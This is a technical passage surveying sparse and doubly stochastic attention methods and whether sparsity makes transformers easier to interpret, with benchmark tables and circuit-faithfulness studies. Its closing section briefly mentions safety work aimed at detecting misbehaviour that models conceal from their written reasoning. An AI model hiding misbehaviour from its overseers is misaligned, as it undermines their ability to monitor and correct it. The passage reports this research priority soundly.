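In *Sinkformers*, Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) replaced softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm inside transformers, after noticing that the column sums of ordinary attention matrices approach one during training. Three to five normalisation steps, counting rows and columns separately, were usually enough, although their best model for recognising 3D shapes used 21. They always finished on a row step, so each row sums to exactly one and each column only approximately.

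Each step takes about n² operations, which is little compared with the rest of the model. On film reviews, a pass through the training data took 4 minutes 22 seconds instead of 4 minutes 2 seconds. Median accuracy on 3D shapes rose from 86.3% to 88.4% in one architecture, but only from 92.5% to 92.8% in a stronger one. In translation, the BLEU score hardly changed, at 34.73 compared with 34.68.

Doubly stochastic attention tends to be less sparse than softmax. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard, 2026) shows an image model in which softmax concentrates attention on a few tokens and Sinkhorn spreads it much more evenly. The total attention weight a token receives cannot exceed one, so a single token cannot absorb most of the attention from all the others. This prevents attention sinks, but it also removes one way for softmax heads to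 stay idle.

Lapenna and colleagues also studied rank collapse, in which all tokens end up with the same vector. They proved that in a network of Sinkhorn attention layers alone, each layer roughly cubes the differences between tokens. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. Softmax attention collapses in the same way. The proof assumes attention scores close to zero, which already make attention nearly even. In the full transformers they trained, collapse came later with Sinkhorn than with softmax, and residual connections were essential with both.

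More recent accuracy figures are less favourable to plain Sinkhorn attention. *LOTFormer* (Shahbazi, Thrash and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small image classifier got 72.2% of images right with softmax and 70.2% with Sinkhorn. The classifier reached 70.1% with ESPFormer, another doubly stochastic method from 2025, and 74.8% with the paper's own method, LOTFormer. LOTFormer sends attention from queries to a small number r of learned intermediate points, then from those points to keys, using Sinkhorn's algorithm for both stages. Its computation grows like nr instead of n².

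Most of LOTFormer's improvement came from exempting one token from the constraint, the summary token that image classifiers often use to gather information from the whole image. When this token had to obey the constraint, accuracy was 68.2%, four points below softmax. Giving it ordinary softmax attention raised accuracy to 73.2%, and two other changes unrelated to the constraint added the rest. The intermediate points also make a true matching impossible, because a permutation matrix for n tokens has n linearly independent rows and LOTFormer's matrix has at most r (32 in this model).

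Standard language models cannot use any of these methods directly because, as with one-to-one matchings, a causal mask would force every token to attend only to itself. Shahbazi and colleagues therefore limit their method to attention in both directions. In translation models, they changed only the encoder, which reads the whole source sentence at once. Sander and colleagues did the same.

*Sparse Sinkhorn Attention* (2020) handles the causal mask by rearranging whole blocks of text and leaving later blocks out of the normalisation. But the same problem arises with blocks, so a causal version cannot keep both the row and column sums exact if blocks exchange information.

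### Attention built from maximum and addition

Some algorithms need the largest of several sums, which a weighted average can only approximate. To find the longest route through a network of one-way roads, for example, an algorithm repeatedly updates each point with the largest value of "length so far plus next road". Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, built an attention head that computes this kind of maximum directly:

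score(i, j) = −[max(qᵢ − kⱼ) − min(qᵢ − kⱼ)]

output(i) = the largest value of score(i, j) + vⱼ over all tokens j.

The first line subtracts the key from the query entry by entry, and the score is minus the range of the differences. If the query is (0, 2) and the key is (1, 1), the differences are −1 and 1, so the score is −2. The second line applies separately to each number in the value vector. With scores of 0, −1 and −4 and values of 3, 5 and 6, the sums are 3, 4 and 2, so the output is the largest, 4, from the second token.

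Barring ties, each output number comes from the one token with the highest sum, so the other tokens have no influence on it, however many there are. The head still has a useful gradient because the selected token's score is part of the output, whereas in ordinary hard attention a small change in a score leaves the output the same. Tokens that are not selected get no gradient.

Hashemi and colleagues proved that T layers with N heads each can reproduce T steps of such an algorithm on a network of N points. The models they trained had one layer and two heads, so the theorem does not explain their performance on larger problems. They trained the models on inputs of length 8 and tested them on inputs of length 64, or 16 for graphs. The table gives F1 scores for five of the eleven tasks, with the adaptive temperature of Veličković and colleagues as a second comparison.

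| Task | Softmax | Adaptive temperature | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the outer points of a set | 45% | 49% | 95% |
| Finding the k-th smallest number | 3% | 17% | 68% |
| Finding connected points in a graph | 40% | 52% | 71% |
| Deciding whether some numbers add up to a target | 18% | 30% | 80% |
| Deciding whether three numbers add up to a target | 81% | 80% | 82% |

Tropical attention also had the lowest error on the other six tasks, though sometimes by a small margin. With numbers outside the training range, it did best on eight of the eleven tasks. On finding the k-th smallest number, for example, it scored 44% while both alternatives scored zero. With random changes to the inputs, it did best on ten of the eleven.

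Longer inputs can change how often each answer is correct. Among 64 whole numbers between −5 and 5, some subset almost always adds up to a target between 1 and 10. A model that always answered yes would therefore have scored close to 100% on the fourth task in the table, so the model's 80% is weak evidence that it had learned an algorithm.

Hashemi and colleagues have not tested the method on language. Each head compares every pair of tokens, as in ordinary attention, but it uses maxima and minima instead of the matrix multiplications that GPUs are built to do quickly. The researchers say the extra time and memory could be an obstacle to larger models. Taking a maximum also prevents a head from counting tokens by averaging, which softmax heads can do.

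## Keeping a fixed number of tokens to save computation

Several large language models now use sparse attention, but mainly to save computation. Full attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek-R1, a model with full attention, processes a prompt of 128,000 tokens, attention takes 91% of the time spent in each layer. To reduce this work, developers limit how many tokens each query can attend to, usually to a few thousand.

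### Fixed patterns and top-k selection

The simplest limits depend only on position. A window lets each token attend to the most recent tokens, and a stride lets it attend to earlier tokens at regular intervals. Some designs add a few global tokens that exchange information with all the others. These patterns determine in advance which entries the GPU can skip, which avoids the slowdown caused by irregular zeros. But a fixed pattern may exclude the token that matters. With a window of 512 tokens, a name 4,900 tokens back can influence the current token only through a chain of at least ten layers.

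Top-k attention instead selects tokens by content, keeping the k highest scores in each row and applying softmax only to those. In "the cat sat down", with k = 2, "down" attends only to "cat" and "sat". But finding the highest scores normally requires computing all of them, which developers want to avoid. Current systems therefore use an indexer, a small network that estimates which tokens are worth attending to with little computation.

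### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works

The Chinese company DeepSeek added an indexer to an existing model with full attention, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the indexer computes

I(t, s) = w₁ · max(0, q₁ · k) + … + w_H · max(0, q_H · k).

Here k is the indexer's own key for s, and each of the indexer's H small heads computes a query q and a weight w from t. Suppose two heads have weights 1 and 0.5, and their dot products with the key are 2 and −3. The negative product counts as zero, so the score is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. The indexer scores every earlier token, but each score takes little computation because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

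The layer then keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores, and all its heads compute ordinary softmax attention over that same set. At the end of a 128,000-token text, about 98.4% of the attention weights in each row are exactly zero.

Like any hard choice, the selection has no useful gradient. DeepSeek avoided the need for one by giving the indexer its own training target. It froze the rest of the model, added up the full attention weights across all heads and rescaled them to sum to one. For 1,000 steps, it trained the indexer to match the resulting distribution p. If p̂ is the softmax of the index scores, the loss for one query is

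p₁ log(p₁/p̂₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/p̂ₙ),

and its gradient with respect to token j's index score is p̂ⱼ − pⱼ. If full attention gives a token a weight of 0.7 and the indexer gives it 0.001, the gradient is about −0.7, which strongly raises the score. In ordinary attention, by contrast, the gradient on a score almost vanishes when the token's weight is that small.

DeepSeek then trained the whole model with sparse attention for another 15,000 steps. The main model learned from the prediction loss, while the indexer continued learning to imitate the main model's attention, now over the selected tokens only. If the indexer misses a useful token at this stage, neither loss directly penalises the mistake, so the indexer's accuracy depends heavily on the first stage.

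Separating the two kinds of training also worked in a smaller experiment. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026), gates trained to imitate a finished model's attention took a fiftieth as many gate-training steps as gates trained together with the model, and did about as well. The finished model's attention was fairly easy to approximate, because 64 of the 512 positions held 90.6% of the attention weight on average.

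DeepSeek found no substantial loss of performance compared with the earlier model, and the sparse version scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. But the sparse version had trained on about 946 billion additional tokens, which could have hidden some of the performance lost to sparsity.

The speed gain is smaller than the share of zeros suggests. NVIDIA found that at 128,000 tokens, the indexer and the selection take 47% of a layer's time in DeepSeek-V3.2, and attention itself takes 24%. If the remaining parts take as long as they do in DeepSeek-R1, the whole layer is about three times as fast as R1's.

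### Newer systems and their speed

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, uses the same mechanism in GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). In some layers, DeepSeek's next series, V4, compresses neighbouring tokens into shared entries before selecting among them, and adds a window of recent, uncompressed tokens. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation per generated token and 10% of its memory for stored keys and values.

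The indexer becomes the slowest part of sparse attention in very long texts. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes 98% of the time a sparse attention layer spends reading a prompt of 10 million tokens. The paper's method groups similar keys into buckets of about eight and compares each query with the average of each bucket. It then attends to up to 4,096 tokens from the best-matching buckets, plus the 512 most recent tokens and four attention sinks. The researchers added it to two existing models by training only a small indexer.

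The table compares each modified model with its original on eight H200 GPUs. Qwen-3.8-27B originally had full attention in the layers that changed, while GLM-5.3-Flash already had sparse attention.

| Model | Length of text | Accuracy on long-text tests | Speed-up, first token | Speed-up, each later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 1 million tokens | Within 5 points | 1.5 times | None |
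| | 10 million | 63.9, original 59.9 | 9.2 times | 2.9 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 million | Within 3 points | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| | 10 million | Within 4 points | 2.2 times | 2.1 times |

A single attention layer sped up much more than the whole model, because the other parts took as long as before. At 10 million tokens, the layer processed the prompt 72.4 times as fast in Qwen and 22.7 times as fast in GLM. Between 2 and 5 million tokens, the modified GLM scored up to 8 points below the original. Qwen's apparent improvement at 10 million tokens could be due to chance, because the test had only 20 prompts for each of its 13 tasks.

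Kubicek and colleagues also trained models of about 500 million parameters with this kind of attention from the start. These models select tokens using attention's own keys and queries rather than a separate indexer. No gradient passes through the selection, so it improves only as the prediction loss adjusts those keys and queries. On retrieval and tracking tasks with 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 34.7 and the new method scored 32.2. Native Sparse Attention, which selects whole blocks of text, scored 19.2, and a fixed window scored 3.0. All three sparse models attended to about 2,560 tokens per query, so the large differences between them came from which tokens they kept.

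### Why the patterns remain hard to read

A limit of 2,048 tokens removes nothing from a shorter text. Researchers typically study circuits with prompts a few dozen tokens long, so DeepSeek-V3.2 would process these prompts with fully dense attention. In a long text, each token has 2,048 incoming edges in every layer, too many for a person to follow. Compression adds another difficulty, because an edge to a compressed entry does not identify a single source token.

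The selected tokens are also not necessarily the important ones. An indexer that imitates attention weights will select attention sinks, which often carry little information. In two reasoning examples from *LISA* (2026), most of the 256 tokens that a similar indexer selected were recent, and the rest included punctuation and attention sinks.

Draye and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting top-k attention as a way to make trained models interpretable. Imposing it after training damages performance. The value of k is hard to choose, because a small k removes necessary edges and a large one leaves too many to interpret. Finally, every query gets the same number of edges, whether it needs none or many.

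The results for Latent Sparse Attention weaken the first objection, since the main Qwen model was frozen and lost at most 5 points at lengths up to a million tokens. But each query could still attend to more than 4,000 tokens. So a limit loose enough to preserve most of a trained model's performance will probably leave far too many edges to read.

### Longer texts than in training

Fixed attention patterns can help models handle text lengths they weren't trained on. Capps (2026), in *Depth-Staggered Fibonacci Spacing for Sparse Attention*, trained language models with 60 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. Each token in the sparse models attended to its nearest neighbours and to tokens at Fibonacci distances (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 987). The best version stretched or compressed these distances by a different amount in each layer. The table gives perplexity on web text, where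 lower is better.

| Attention | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33.4 | 49.2 | 100.4 |
| Fibonacci distances, varied by layer | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Powers of two, same in every layer | 44.8 | 45.0 | 49.9 |

At four times the training length, the dense model's perplexity had tripled, while the best sparse model's had fallen slightly. Capps attributes this to the rotary position encoding. On longer texts, full attention uses distances that never occurred in training, but the Fibonacci pattern uses nearly the same distances at every length. The power-of-two pattern supports this explanation, because its perplexity rose by 11% when longer texts added new distances of 1,024 and 2,048.

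The sparse model gained this stability but had 26% higher perplexity at the training length. The dense model also had no adjustment for longer texts, such as the slower rotations that partly restored retrieval in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Steady perplexity does not show that a model can use distant information, and all the models, dense and sparse, scored zero on a test of recalling associations.

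Top-k selection does not protect a model from unfamiliar distances, because the selected tokens can be anywhere in the text. HiLS, one of the block-selecting models that Hu and colleagues tested, multiplies each block's output by its selection score, so the prediction loss can train that score directly. With a rotary encoding, it retrieved a single item perfectly at its training length of 8,000 tokens but failed every time at 16,000. With an encoding that kept only the fast rotations, it still succeeded 99% of the time at 512,000 tokens. However, 5% of the training examples were retrieval tasks similar to the tests, so the longer tests differed from those examples mainly in length.

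Limiting attention to k tokens stops dispersion from getting worse as the text grows, but it does not guarantee sharp attention. If the scores of 2,048 selected tokens had the average spread measured in Gemma 2B, no token could receive more than about 14% of the weight. The indexer also has to find the right tokens among a growing number of candidates, and Native Sparse Attention often failed to do this in the same experiments.

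Dense attention can also improve on long texts without setting any attention weights to zero. With the same position encoding, Hu and colleagues multiplied the queries by a factor that grew slowly with position. This raised single-item retrieval accuracy at 128,000 tokens from zero to 98% without retraining, compared with 9% for Native Sparse Attention.

A larger HiLS model, with 1.4 billion parameters, matched full attention on short tasks and worked much better on long texts, according to *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (2026). The full-attention model used a rotary position encoding, which may account for part of the difference.

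### When selection speeds up learning

Selecting a few tokens may also help a model learn faster. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) compared attention patterns on eight artificial tasks, such as evaluating nested operations on lists. With k = 5, top-k attention learned faster on seven of them. On the list task, it reached 95% training accuracy in 121 passes through the data instead of 167. On the task with the largest gain, it took 6 passes instead of 53. Windows and blocks that also kept five tokens did not consistently help.

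Their explanation is that top-k attention can make the training loss less sensitive to changes in the parameters, which allows faster learning. Let δ be the spread of all the scores in a row, δₖ the spread of the selected ones, and Δ the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one. Their upper bound on how much attention changes with the query-key matrix is lower for top-k attention if

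δ − δₖ > log[2(1 + 1/Δ)].

If Δ is 0.5, the spread of the selected scores must be at least 1.8 smaller than the spread of the whole row. A fixed window has no such advantage in general, because neighbouring tokens can have very different scores. The condition compares upper bounds, so meeting it does not prove that a particular model will learn faster.

These experiments used short inputs (40 tokens in seven tasks and 500 to 600 in the eighth) and tested models only on lengths they had trained on. On four tasks, including parity, every kind of attention did little better than guessing on new examples. On the list task, top-k attention's best accuracy on new examples was 36.3%, compared with 35.1% for full attention.

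## Whether sparser attention makes a model easier to understand

The most direct study of whether sparse attention makes a model easier to understand, published in 2021, found little benefit, even though sparse attention gives a person fewer connections to follow. Later work on other parts of the network helps to explain this result. No published experiment appears to have tested the question by asking people to predict what a sparse model will do.

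### Few weights over mixed vectors

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, varied the sparsity of attention in the kind of text classifier that Jain and Wallace had studied. The texts were film reviews, newsgroup posts and short review sentences. In each model, an encoder (a BiLSTM or a two-layer transformer) computed a vector, called a hidden state, for every word, and an attention step took a weighted average of these vectors. The weights came from softmax, sparsemax or sparsegen, a variant of sparsemax with a setting λ that controls how sparse the weights are.

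The table gives the correlation between attention weights and gradient-based importance, first for the words and then for the hidden states.

| Encoder and attention | Film reviews: words | Hidden states | Newsgroups: words | Hidden states | Short sentences: words | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
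| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

In the BiLSTMs, sparsemax made attention a near-perfect indicator of which hidden states mattered. But the correlation between attention and the importance of the input words fell in four of six comparisons.

The difference arises because a hidden state mixes information from several words, as in Jain and Wallace's models. Suppose the attention step gives all its weight to "sat", but the hidden state for "sat" takes only 40% of its content from that word, with 30% from "cat", 20% from "the" and 10% from "down". Most of the information then comes from other words, even though the row has a single edge. Meister and colleagues measured this mixing on a scale from 0, where one word determines a hidden state, to 1, where all words contribute equally. The averages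 ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and switching to sparsemax changed them by at most 0.10.

The paper's numbers do not support some of its conclusions. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix words more, but mixing fell slightly with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons. They also write that importance spread over more words as attention became sparser. A larger λ makes attention sparser, and the correlations they print between λ and that spread run from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean that importance spread over fewer words. Their main finding still stands, since importance remained spread over many words at every level of sparsity.

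These were small classifiers, and making the final attention step sparse does not stop a BiLSTM from mixing words beforehand. A transformer with sparse attention in every layer mixes less, but the mixing still builds up quickly. If each token takes information from itself and two others in every layer, its vector can depend on 3⁴ = 81 tokens after four layers. However, Meister and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did make explanations more useful.

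### Complexity outside the attention matrix

A model with sparser attention still has to do the computation its task requires, and much of that can happen in the MLPs between attention steps. If one head fetches the digit 4 and another fetches the digit 7, the attention matrices look the same whether the MLP then adds the digits, multiplies them or picks the larger one.

Selection can also happen in the vectors that travel along the edges. A head that attends only to "cat", whose value is 2, outputs 2. A head that attends equally to four tokens also outputs 2 if "cat" has a value of 8 and the other three have values of 0. In the bracket models of Wen and colleagues, this kind of selection happened in the values while attention stayed uniform. A single edge can also serve several purposes, as in the line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied with HeadVis.

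The attention matrix also does not show the rule that determines when one token attends to another. If query tokens and key tokens can each have any of 1,000 features, the attention score can depend on a million pairs of features. Some large weights may even connect features that never occur together, which Transformer Circuits Thread describes as interference.

### Sparse weights

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues, including Draye, distinguish training methods that make features sparse from those that make weights or attention sparse. Sparse weights constrain a model the most because they limit its MLPs, values and attention scores.

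Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they froze as many units as they could at their average values while keeping the loss at 0.15, and counted the non-zero weights in what remained. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in dense models that predicted code equally well.

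One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and 9 weights. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. The first identifies the token as a quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A person can check every step because the key and the value are each a single number.

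Circuits for harder tasks were harder to interpret. To track whether a variable holds a set or a string, the model used two heads with four query-key channels and three value channels, and Gao and colleagues call this circuit only partially interpretable. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely. Describing a circuit for one task also leaves most of its parts' connections unexplained. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 such connections, plus another 1,217 through components that the researchers left out of their description.

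Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Making the models wider improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect such models ever to match the leading ones.

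They therefore also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

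### Sparse neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts activity instead of weights. Its five-layer language model was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute to the output for a given token.

The test of whether neurons had a clear meaning used GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI. It wrote a description of each neuron based on the passages that activated it most, then used only that description to judge which of 20 other passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score over 100 neurons was 0.866 in the sparse model, compared with 0.605 in a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with equally wide MLPs scored 0.667, so most of the improvement came from sparsity rather than width.

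The circuits were small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons are enough to preserve 95% of that. Some respond to words such as "something", one represents hunger, and others promote verbs. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, and the median circuit had 12.

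However, these circuits contain only MLP neurons. The attention heads keep running when the researchers switch the other neurons off, so the 12 neurons do not explain how the information reached the last word. Each circuit also covers only one prompt.

The model needs eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. This penalty is smaller than the one Gao and colleagues report, although the two are not directly comparable. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires MLPs about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

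### Models that convert into programs

The transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs* are designed to be readable. Each token's vector is a list of named variables, and no component can overwrite another's variable. A head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and a table pairs every possible query value with exactly one key value. The head attends to the closest token with the matching key value, or to the first token if none matches, and copies that token's value variable into a new slot. After training, each MLP becomes a lookup table, and the whole model becomes a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

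This makes each edge's rule and content explicit, but the whole program can still be hard to follow. An MLP that reads two variables with 50 possible values each needs a table of 2,500 entries. Accuracy is also lower on harder tasks. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* reports the best programs from 48 model designs, each trained five times. Six of the nine tasks show the range of accuracy.

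| Task | Single tokens correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Counting how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Checking nested brackets of two types | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Addition with hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking values by how often they occur | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Better training examples raised accuracy on addition to 76.3% and on addition with hints to 84.2%. Part of the difficulty comes from converting soft choices to hard ones. At one point in training, an addition model with soft choices got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2%.

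The ranking task shows how readable steps can produce an output that is hard to explain. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program should have output 4, 3, 1 but output 4, 4, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s. The error arose in the last step, which adds up learned weights for many variables. For the second place, before the count was added, the correct answer, 3, scored 15.89 and 4 scored 15.80. Adding the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45. The researchers could trace this one mistake, but they did not recover the program's general method of ranking.

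### Small, faithful and predictive

A small circuit may misrepresent the model, and a faithful one may still not let a person predict what the model will do on new inputs. These properties need separate tests, and researchers have measured the first far more often than the others. (Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating claims of this kind.)

| What the method restricts | Circuit size | Faithfulness | Prediction on new inputs | Cost |
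|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (Draye and colleagues) | 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges | Circuits had to preserve 90% of the effect | Not tested | Perplexity up 2–4% |
| Weights (Gao and colleagues) | About 16 times smaller | Tested by keeping the circuit and by removing it | Two kinds of failure predicted from one circuit | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Active neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | Median of 12 neurons | Circuits had to preserve 95% of one probability | Tested for single neurons only | Eight times as many neurons |
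| All components (transformer programs) | No comparable measure | Exact for the finished model | Every input checked, for one small task | Low accuracy on some tasks |

A circuit can have fewer edges just because the model has fewer weights. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed 70% of the weights from an image transformer and retrained it briefly. Its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 80.4%, and the circuits for recognising single categories had about 2.5 times fewer edges. But removing 70% of weights at random would leave about 3.3 times fewer edges between the same nodes, so the reduction is not evidence that the model became simpler. The circuits used about as many nodes as before, or more. The neurons were no more specific to one category, and the features a sparse autoencoder found were no easier to interpret.

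The two results are compatible because Zhang pruned a finished model, whereas Gao and colleagues made theirs much sparser and did so during training. The results suggest that a model's internal organisation has to change during training before sparsity helps.

### Circuits that misrepresent the model

Gao and colleagues found that freezing everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on the circuit's task, while freezing the circuit itself severely damaged that performance. They acknowledge that this test is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

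*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) showed that a circuit can perform well and still misrepresent how the model works. Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and found smaller circuits than in a dense model on two of three tasks, with a mixed result on the third. He then made up a nonsense task that required continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". If a method can find a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned, its explanation of a behaviour the model did learn may also be partly false.

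One circuit for "he" and "she" leaves out the attention pattern. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last word to the name, but in the circuit the same head attends equally to every word, and its values are large only on names. The output is similar, but the circuit does not show the step in which the model selects the name.

Another task used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned with prompts that always named one man and one woman. A circuit that uses only the second name and predicts the pronoun of the opposite gender does well on these prompts, but fails whenever both people have the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that was accurate on the original prompts. On same-gender prompts, many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, while the full model gave it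 an average probability of 0.81.

Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues froze removed nodes at their averages, while Drori set them to zero. Setting them to zero may give more faithful circuits, but it also gave larger ones, with about 100 nodes for the simple choice between "he" and "she".

The feature explanations that Draye and colleagues give for sparse attention have a similar weakness, because they rely on cross-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, on a toy model with a known circuit, that such a transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produces the same behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues tested ordinary transcoders, which replace one MLP at a time, against the true neurons of their sparse model. The average similarity between a neuron's output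 direction and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Draye and colleagues also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

Accurate replacements can also be hard to interpret. In seven audio models, *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* found a correlation of only 0.123 between how well a transcoder predicted the next layer and the degree to which its features each had a single meaning.

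### Predicting what a model will do

Gao and colleagues come closest to predicting how a whole model behaves. Their bracket-counting circuit averages over all the preceding text, so an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should cause an error. When they added such a comment, the model closed a simple list as if it were nested. Together with the model's failures on long lists, this is good evidence that they understood the circuit. But they chose to study circuits that looked simple, and they did not test whether a second group of people could do as well with a dense model's circuit.

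Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested predictions on a larger scale, for one weight at a time. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, writes about 100 short Python functions meant to identify where in a text the weight matters. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the function applies cuts the increase to 0.001, the function recovers 0.9 of the effect. If restoring it only in the other places leaves an increase of 0.008, those places recover 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, and a function passes at 0.75. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, which rules out functions that apply everywhere.

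The best function for each weight then had to pass reliably on ten new stretches of text.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model by Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

This supports the claim that sparse weights are easier to describe, although at least 85% of them still had no reliable description. The functions also predict only when a weight matters, not what it does or what the model will output. All the weights came from MLPs, so the result is not evidence about attention. The new text also came from the same source as the old.

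Researchers can sometimes check a transformer program on every possible input. The counting program in the table of tasks was perfect on its test sample, but an automatic search found that it answered "six" when given seven copies of 4. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but could not output "seven", because no training example had needed that answer. Five models retrained with larger counts were right on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven values drawn from six symbols.

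A direct test of understanding would give people circuits from a sparse model and a dense model of equal accuracy, then score how well they predict each model's behaviour on prompts that weren't used to build either circuit. Until someone runs this test, we know that smaller circuits give people less to read, but not whether they help people understand the model better.

### A change of priorities

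The largest interpretability teams have moved away from explaining whole models. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted actions. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

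Work of this kind needs methods that apply to models already in use. Training a weight-sparse model from scratch cannot meet that need at current costs. Gated attention comes closer because it starts from an existing model, but it produces a different model.
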